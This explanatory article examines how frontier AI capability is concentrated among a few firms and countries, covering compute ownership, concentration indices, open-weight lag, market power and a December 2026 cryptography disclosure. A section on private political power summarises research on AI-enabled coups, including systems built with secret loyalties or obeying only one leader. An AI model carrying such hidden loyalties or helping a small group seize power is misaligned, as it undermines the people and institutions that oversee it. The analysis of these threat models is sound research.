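# Government scrutiny of AI capability concentration in private or foreign hands

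## What does it mean for AI capability to be concentrated in private or foreign hands?

Artificial intelligence (AI) capability is concentrated when only a few organisations or countries can build, run or withhold frontier models. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given time; *What Are Frontier Models?*, a glossary page from the chip designer NVIDIA, defines the term in much the same way. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is no longer there, even though it works as well as it did then, so a company or country can keep everything it has and still fall behind.

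A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier models. Governments have begun to treat this as a problem separate from whether any particular model is safe. They review foreign purchases of AI companies, restrict chip exports, examine deals between cloud providers and AI developers, fund their own computing centres, and debate whether the state should own shares in the leading firms. Some of these measures respond to concerns about private power, and others to concerns about dependence on another country.

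### What goes into a frontier model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer learns during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a neural network's simple processing units. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better next time. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

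To produce the weights, developers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. They then "pre-train" the model on this data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the result with worked examples, human ratings and rewards for correct answers. This stage needs less computing but a great deal of labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

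AI developers spend most of their money on compute, the processing power used to train and run their models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* examines the accounts of Anthropic in the United States and MiniMax and Z.ai in China, and finds that each spent more on compute than on everything else combined, including salaries and marketing. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate that, of the company's $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025, about $4.1 billion went on compute for training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this paid for research and development, and less than a third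 for serving customers.

These sums are much larger than the price of training any one model, because most research compute goes to work that never becomes a product. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. A competitor who learns from the leader which ideas worked can skip much of this exploration and reach a similar result for a fraction of the cost, which can shorten the leader's advantage.

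Keeping up with the leading AI developer as it advances takes hardware and capital on a large scale. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, most of it on infrastructure and about half of the total before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the planned spending equals about thirteen years of revenue, so the company depends on fast growth or on investors willing to wait for it.

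AI developers also need data and skilled staff. Anyone can copy much of the public web, but Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, note that outsiders cannot access Google's search records, Meta's social media posts, or Microsoft's professional profiles and software code. Sites such as Reddit have also begun to charge for material that AI developers used to take for free. Marty and Warin conclude that data and compute now determine who can train a leading model, more than talent or clever design. They also report the opposing view of Abbott and Marar that open data, synthetic data and better algorithms let small firms overcome a shortage of data and compute. The two views are partly compatible, since better methods do lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability, but the firms with the most compute can adopt the same methods and spend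 the savings on more capable models.

AI developers depend on a chain of suppliers, which the economist Akimitsu (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence* as a stack in which models depend on compute, compute on chips, and chips on manufacturing machines, electricity and refined minerals. A supplier that nobody can replace has leverage over everyone further along the chain, however small its share of the final cost. For example, some chips require gallium, a minor metal, and manufacturers who cannot get it cannot make those chips at any price.

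### How the capability reaches others

Very few users of a frontier model hold its weights. Instead, they usually pay for access over the internet. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and answers requests through its own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests automatically. The developer sets the price and terms, sees the traffic, and can change or withdraw the model. According to *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI altered the GPT-3.5 access points they were built on.

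A developer can also decline to sell. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos models only to a selected group of companies, for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, cites this in a 2026 policy brief as an example of how early partnership with a developer can give large firms an undue advantage. The caution may well have been justified, but it left a private company to choose who would have the capability first.

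Cloud companies also resell AI models made by other developers. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Bedrock, while Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and that both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, calculates that Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion for compute. A customer choosing among their clouds may therefore be choosing among resellers of the same model.

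Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Neither the developer nor its government can take a model back from people who have already downloaded it, whether it is dangerous or useful. Users still need to own or rent chips to run it. Most releases also leave out the training data and training code, so recipients can adapt the model to a local language or a special task, but the release does not give them the means to build its successor.

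Capability also spreads by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its capability. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation works on closed models too, since the copier needs only their answers, so a developer that sells access to its model also provides some of what others need to imitate it. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

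According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), open weights, smaller models and rented cloud capacity make it easier to enter the market, but new firms building applications often still depend on infrastructure from a few incumbents. A firm or government that can only use a model is less independent than one that can keep using it against the supplier's wishes, or one that can build the next model.

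### Three meanings of concentration

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that a market has few sellers, that few organisations can build frontier models, or that those organisations are based in few countries. These three kinds of concentration can differ widely from one another.

Suppose that five rival laboratories can build frontier models, that all five are in one country, and that each has a fifth of world sales. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. Here the HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000, a little above the 1,800 threshold that US agencies use for a highly concentrated market. Buyers at home can still choose among five competing suppliers, and prices may fall quickly. But if market shares are counted by country, one country has the whole market and the index is 100² = 10,000, its maximum. The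 five rivals amount to a monopoly for buyers abroad, because a single government could order all of them to stop selling.

The numbers can also move separately:

| Change to the example | HHI by seller | HHI by builder | HHI by country of builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal laboratories in one country | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fifty equal resellers now sell the five laboratories' models | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
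| Two of the original five merge | 2,800 | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| One of the original five moves abroad | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,800 |

A market with fifty resellers of AI models looks almost perfectly competitive, even if no new company has learned to build them. Blocking a merger between AI developers would protect customers everywhere from losing a supplier, but it would not help a foreign government that fears an export ban. Moving a laboratory abroad would ease that fear considerably without adding a competitor.

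Actual figures also show much higher concentration among countries than among developers. Akimitsu calculates an index of around 490 for the organisations that develop leading models and one above 5,500 for the countries they come from. Both figures use a broad count of models, and the country figure covers only part of 2026. The OECD likewise finds that firms keep overtaking one another at the frontier, while the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models, also separates these levels, tracking market share by model, developer and nation.

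It can be hard to say which country holds an AI capability, because a data centre can stand in one state, belong to a company from a second and run chips manufactured in a third. Marty and Warin cite a survey by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu that found 24 countries with facilities able to train a full-scale model. Far fewer have a company of their own that trains one at the frontier. The host country can tax a data centre, regulate it or cut off its electricity, but hosting it does not give the country the staff, training methods or model weights of the company that rents it. Hardware ownership is an equally poor guide to who holds the capability. Epoch AI estimates that the parent companies of Google's and Meta's AI laboratories own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but it is unclear whether the laboratories themselves use even half of that.

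### Private hands and foreign hands

The worry about AI capability in private hands is that a company's managers, who answer mainly to its investors, will decide who may use a powerful model, at what price, for which purposes and how soon, even though these decisions affect everyone. Brookings calls the alternative to open competition "privately governed intelligence". According to the OECD, a country that relies on foreign suppliers for its AI is exposed to their pricing power, interruptions of service, selective access and export controls.

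Whether a company counts as private or foreign depends on the government, and the same company can be both. Anthropic is a private company to the US government and a foreign one to the governments of France, India and China. Likewise, Z.ai is private to the Chinese government and foreign to the US government.

The difference matters because it determines what a government can do. A home government can legislate for the company, tax it, inspect it, take it to court or buy its shares. A foreign government has power mainly over the company's sales, investments and data centres on its own territory. It also risks being cut off by either the company or the company's home state. Home-government powers that reassure citizens, such as the power to order a developer to stop serving a customer, also alarm buyers abroad.

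A remedy for one worry can therefore leave the other untouched or make it worse. If the United States broke up its largest AI companies, Europe would have more American suppliers, but they would still be subject to the same government. If a European state heavily subsidized a single national champion, it would depend less on foreign suppliers but more on one domestic firm. Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated inputs in the supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands, so governments must contest them through export controls and industrial policy.

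Governments have several instruments for acting on capability concentration, each with its own point of attack.

| What the instrument acts on | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Investment screening; structural separation |
| Inputs | Outbound investment control; export controls |
| Purchases | Limits on foreign models and clouds; public procurement rules |
| Market conduct | Merger control; antitrust enforcement |
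| Public supply | National compute programmes |
| Public shareholding | Public equity stakes |
| Direct oversight | Licences and charters; inspection and testing |

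## How concentrated is frontier AI today?

Three American companies made the three AI models that scored highest on Artificial Analysis' index in late November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into this index, with equal weight for office work, coding, science and general questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported on 18 November.

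The order changes quickly. Google held first place only three weeks before that date. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave its model 59 points on 28 October, one ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Less than eight weeks earlier, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Google seventh, behind, in order, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, so its climb is better evidence that a rich company can catch up than that a new one can.

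Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 points in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. Two of the six, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, are Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only three points behind the leader. One or two developers had held the frontier alone for most of the time since late 2022.

By 27 October the field had narrowed again. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and the best Google model was eight points behind the leader. Part of the change may come from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis had just replaced several of its evaluations, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Between two and six companies were therefore "at the frontier" in 2026, depending on the month and on how close to the top a model has to be.

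The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* uses a wider definition of the frontier that includes price. It plots the best performance a customer can buy at each price and counts the developers on that line. Their number rose from two to eight over three years, and a developer usually stays on the line for only a few months. The OECD concludes that firms strongly contest technological leadership, even though two countries dominate. It still calls the market highly oligopolistic, because so few firms can afford to enter.

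User preferences give a different order. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google held the top three places on 22 November and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd, with 1,488 points against the leader's 1,527. On the Elo scale, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. Many users would hardly notice the difference in ordinary conversation, though they might on a long programming task.

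### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI found in May that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score, then measures how long ago a closed model reached the best open model's current score. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

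How far open models lag behind the frontier varies by task. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

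The gap between the best closed and best open-weight models widened more sharply when Artificial Analysis moved to its new index in October, from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60 per cent of the index. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into their data, so public tests may have made the open models look better than they are. But the new index also gives more weight to long scientific and coding tasks, at which the closed models may simply be better, and the published scores are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributes. The comparison also favoured the open side by counting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro before the company had released the weights.

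Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are also a rough guide to the distance between the two countries. Reports in the autumn of 2026 disagreed about whether that distance was shrinking or growing. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese developers were catching up through greater efficiency. US agencies had accused six of them of training on American models, but analysts thought this only partly explained their progress. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. When the lag is only a few months, a single strong or missed release can halve or double it, so neither report establishes a trend.

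### Who owns the compute?

Ownership of computing power is more stable than the rankings and is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated in April that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total.

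Epoch AI starts with total chip sales and divides them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts each chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, and the estimates for some buyers are very uncertain.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, less than any one of the leading American owners. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Adding it would raise China's share of the world total to between 8 and 10 per cent, but would change the overall balance only slightly.

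In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They worked out the site's power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units in satellite pictures. They then inferred which chips it holds from Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips are deployed four months after sale. One 910C does about 76 per cent of the work of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each do about two and a half times as much as the H100.

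The Horinger site has about 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A country can spread its chips over many medium-sized sites, so comparing individual sites is a better guide to how large a single Chinese training run could easily be than to national capacity.

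The largest site does not stay the largest for long. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the lead has passed between sites linked to Google, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta. At that rate, a company would have to more than triple the size of its largest site each year to keep the lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Some of this compute belongs to rivals. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. The owner therefore has leverage over the developer, at least when the contract comes up for renewal, which a ranking of developers alone would not show.

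A developer's capabilities depend on how much compute it can put into one project. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, uses this to explain why, in its scenario, the United States has five times as much compute as China but a lead of only three to six months. American chips are divided among many companies and uses. China could narrow the gap by pooling its own chips in fewer companies, which would make AI less concentrated in the United States but more concentrated within China.

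### Calculating concentration, and choosing the market

The HHI turns figures like these into a single number. Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the result gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, here about 3.3. The American threshold of 1,800 comes from the 2023 merger guidelines of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. This market is far above that threshold, and it also exceeds the 2,500 threshold in the 2010 guidelines. A merger between the two smallest firms would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, well above the 100-point increase at which the agencies presume harm in such a market.

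Calculating market concentration is easy, but someone first has to define the market. Full lists of market shares for AI do not exist, but the partial figures are enough to calculate a minimum HHI. The OECD, citing Gambacorta and Shreeti, reports that the three largest cloud companies held 74 per cent of the cloud market in 2023. The lowest HHI consistent with this figure comes from splitting the 74 per cent equally among the three and ignoring all other companies. The table applies the same method to the other markets.

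| Market | Known shares | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | No reliable public figures | Unknown |
| Cloud computing, 2023 | Three firms with 74% | 1,825 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs), 2023 | Nvidia with 90% | 8,100 |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Google with about 25%, four others with about 46% | About 1,150 |
| AI compute by owner's country, end of 2025 | United States with at least 71% | About 5,040 |

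Cloud computing is just over the American threshold even on the most favourable assumption. AI compute is probably under the threshold when each owner is counted separately and far over it when owners are grouped by country. Akimitsu's figures for leading models show the same contrast.

Even a small change in how the market is defined can change Nvidia's share considerably. Its 90 per cent is a share of GPUs, which exclude the processors Google designs for itself. Google's processors alone amount to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, about a fifth of all AI compute. A company choosing hardware for training may treat Google's processors as a substitute for GPUs, in which case Nvidia's share is well below 90 per cent, but the higher figure is more accurate for a company whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips.

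Market share is even harder to measure for chatbots. The OECD notes that the data are difficult to obtain. Different measures would also give different results. A company with hundreds of millions of free users may have a large share of conversations but a modest share of revenue, while one that sells mainly to programmers may have the reverse. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, but calculating its market share would require comparable figures for every other company.

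### Why scale favours a few firms

Developing a frontier model costs a great deal upfront, while serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on research and training, and then $50 a year on computing for each user. With 100 million users, its average cost per user is $50 + $50 = $100. A rival that spends the same amount on an equally good model but has only 10 million users has an average cost of $500 + $50 = $550. The rival must charge more than five times as much to break even, or find investors who will cover the loss.

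Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. In the example, one firm serves all 100 million users for $10 billion, while two firms with 50 million users each would spend $15 billion between them, because both pay for the research. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), argue that economies of scale and scope like these could push the market towards concentration, even though the leading developers now compete fiercely. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extend the argument to the whole supply chain, where chips and cloud computing also have very high entry costs.

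Having many customers can add to a developer's advantage. The developer sees which tasks customers bring, where its model fails and which answers they accept, and it can use this to train a better model, which then attracts more customers. The OECD lists such feedback loops among the structural risks to competition. They cannot be decisive yet, because Google overtook two companies that had been ahead of it all summer, and Moonshot came within three points of the top.

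Ownership across several layers may matter more. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them in its search engine. It pays only what its computing costs, while a developer that rents also pays the cloud company's profit margin. Google can also bundle a model with products people already use and sell at a discount for longer. When it launched Gemini 4 Argon at half price in September, the model cost $1.99 per test task, compared with $3.26 for OpenAI's equally capable GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). At full price, Argon would have cost $3.98. Such a discount benefits customers today, but its effect on competition depends on whether rivals without a search business can survive it.

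The natural-monopoly argument has weak points. Serving customers is expensive in AI, unlike in most software, and took about two-fifths of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more computing per request than chatbots. When the cost per user is high, spreading the fixed cost over more users saves proportionately less. Chips are also scarce, so no single company could serve the whole market now, even with the best model.

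Customers also want different things. Claude Fable 5.2 scores four points higher than Gemini 4 Neon but costs $26.54 per test task rather than $6.44, so some buyers pay for the higher score and others take the cheaper model. And a telephone network lasts for decades, whereas a frontier model may lead for three weeks. The incumbent has to pay the fixed cost repeatedly, and each round gives rivals another chance to get ahead. But each round also costs more. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. The leading model can therefore change often even as fewer companies can afford to compete.

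### What spreads capability

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI released a model one point below the leader that cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for the leader. The number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The OECD notes that total bills may still rise because agents use many more tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge.

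Followers also spend less than leaders, because they can hire people who have worked at the frontier, train their models on the leader's answers and start from open-weight models. In the example above, a follower that needs $1 billion instead of $5 billion to reach the same quality four months later can break even with a fifth as many customers. Imitation therefore weakens the scale advantage wherever four-month-old capability is good enough.

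Open-weight models seem to be good enough for a large part of the market. Cloutier and colleagues judge that models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. Yet customers were still paying Anthropic at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, so either the remaining difference in quality is worth a lot to them or switching is harder than you would expect from the test scores. Cheap imitation also reduces what a leader can earn from its research, which may mean that only companies with other sources of income keep developing frontier models.

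### Would AI that speeds up AI research widen the gap?

AI developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, the developer reaches the next model sooner, and a small lead could grow. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. The OECD names self-improving AI and selective access to frontier models as possible sources of a lasting lead, since a developer can keep its best research tool to itself.

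The effect on competition depends on how much more the leader speeds up than its followers. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and AI then speeds up the leader's research by 50 per cent and the follower's by 20 per cent. Over a year, the leader makes 18 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 14.4, so the gap grows from 4 months' worth of progress to 7.6. A measure like Epoch AI's would rise only from four months to about five, because the leader, at its new speed, would have passed the follower's current level about five months earlier. The difference in capability can therefore grow even when the lag in months is steady.

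If the leader and the follower both speed up by 50 per cent, the gap in capability stays the same and the follower closes it in less time. Both could speed up because most developers sell access to good research tools. A follower can rent a strong model, or download one that is a few months old, and use it for its own experiments. Chips could then become the main constraint, since automated researchers still need compute to test their ideas, and that would favour the companies and the country that already own most of the compute. But growth in compute has limits too. Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that accelerating further would require dramatic economic changes.

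The record of 2026 fits both accounts. The open-weight lag is slightly longer and the gap on the new Artificial Analysis index is wider, as expected if the leaders' advantage is growing. The change of tests may explain much of the wider gap. However, Google rose from seventh place to first while Anthropic and OpenAI had better models to do research with. Any research advantage those models gave was not yet large enough in the autumn of 2026 to stop a rival with more chips from taking the lead.

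## Why would a government object to concentration?

A government may object to concentrated AI capability because it fears high prices, private political power, capabilities that the state lacks, breakdowns, or dependence on another country. It can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. The rapid changes in 2026 in which company leads in AI help keep prices down, but a French ministry worried about dependence gains little when one American company overtakes another.

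### Market power

A seller without rivals usually earns most by charging more and serving fewer people. If a service costs $10 per customer to run, and a hundred potential customers value it at $11, $12 and so on up to $110, a lone seller earns the most at a price of about $60. The 49 customers who value the service at less than that go without, although each would have paid more than the $10 it costs to serve them. Competitors would push the price towards $10.

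Narechania and Sitaraman also expect concentration to slow innovation. A cloud company that sells its own AI models can charge rival developers more for compute, or give its own models the best place in its store. Founders and investors who expect this may put their money elsewhere, so some useful products may never be built.

The best evidence comes from chips, where Nvidia dominates the market for GPUs and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines needed to make the smallest chips. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, cost $10,000, and that the H100, released in 2022, cost $40,000 and had about three times the performance. On those figures, the same amount of computing cost about a third more after two years, though it normally gets cheaper. But demand for AI chips was growing very fast, and a shortage can raise prices even when there are many sellers.

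The argument is weakest for the models themselves, whose prices have fallen steeply even though few companies sell them. Prices might have fallen faster with cheaper chips, and they may rise when investors stop covering losses, but nobody can test either claim yet. Developers also have to recover their research costs. In the example, a price of $10 would leave nothing for research, so a regulator who saw a price of $30 would need the developer's accounts to tell how much of the $20 difference was due to market power.

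### Private political power

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives examples of the industry's influence in Washington. OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government did not support it enough. People from the industry also took senior posts in the Trump administration, including Michael Kratsios of Scale AI, who became head of the White House science office. Banks and oil companies have similar influence, and access to officials does not prove that the companies changed any decision. AI developers may differ because they also have a large influence over the information people see, which Narechania and Sitaraman count among the dangers to democracy.

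*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the more radical argument that advanced AI could let a small group seize or entrench power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and technicians to keep networks working. Their ability to refuse is one of the main protections against a coup. If AI systems can do the same work, plotters need far fewer people to cooperate.

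Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company could gain such power unintentionally if the government came to depend on its AI for critical operations.

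A short lead might be enough to produce a large advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth keeps speeding up, a leader pulls further ahead even of a rival on the same path. If an economy doubles in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, and a rival follows the same path a year later, the leader is 9 per cent larger after eight years and twice as large after fifteen. If both had kept doubling every eight years, the lead would have stayed at 9 per cent.

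No one has yet taken over a country in this way, so the argument rests on the history of coups and on forecasts of AI capabilities. The step from capability to political control is the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that someone also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other corrections fail. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) similarly holds that AI systems can contribute to a coup, but that an event does not become a coup because AI systems coordinate it.

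Spreading the capability also has risks. The essay *mythos and ai enabled coups* predicts that rival developers, and eventually open models, will match the offensive abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. That would end the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, but it would also let a smaller group disrupt a government at a critical moment.

Governments can also divide control among several suppliers, much as some states divide their armed forces to make coups harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* finds that this helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose a government could restore its systems with cloud A and model X, with cloud B and model X, or with cloud A and model Y. No single supplier can block all three options, but the owners of cloud A and model X can do so together. If cloud A's owner buys the developer of model X, the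 merged company can block all three alone, so a merger can remove a safeguard even when it barely affects prices.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of government as well as company executives. Their argument therefore doesn't generally support moving control of AI from companies to the state, since a president with exclusive control of the best models may be more dangerous than three competing firms.

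### Capabilities that states lack

States have long kept code-breaking and advanced cyberweapons under secrecy laws, a chain of command and, in democracies, some supervision by elected politicians. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that AI companies may acquire similar capabilities for internal use without these checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. Even if that decision was prudent, a company was deciding who could use a capability that would interest any intelligence service.

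The best evidence for this argument is a December 2026 case involving cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and much else online. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models.

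The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public first heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and two other US bodies jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies did not name the companies and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call that day, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

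Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that it was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred them to the US National Security Agency.

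Soghoian reported in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the experts who knew what had been discovered were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else had to guess. One respected programmer inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the discovery might affect a common type of encryption based on elliptic curves. On 30 November, Anthropic had also published a separate, theoretical attack on some of the newer methods, and many people confused the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

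Even the statement of 5 December did not name the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Britain still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Companies with young systems can move faster than a health service or a tax office, but these companies also know exactly what is wrong with the cryptography they are replacing.

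There is a good case for the secrecy, because publishing an attack on cryptography in use would help criminals and hostile states before defenders could respond. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms in detail, because neither attack affected any system in use. But in December, two companies and one government decided who could know, and in what order. Outsiders could not check the assurance that there was no immediate threat or tell how long the companies had waited before reporting. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, referred to a commitment that frontier developers had made in an accord with the White House. A state that relies on such a commitment needs the companies to keep it even when doing so is against their interests.

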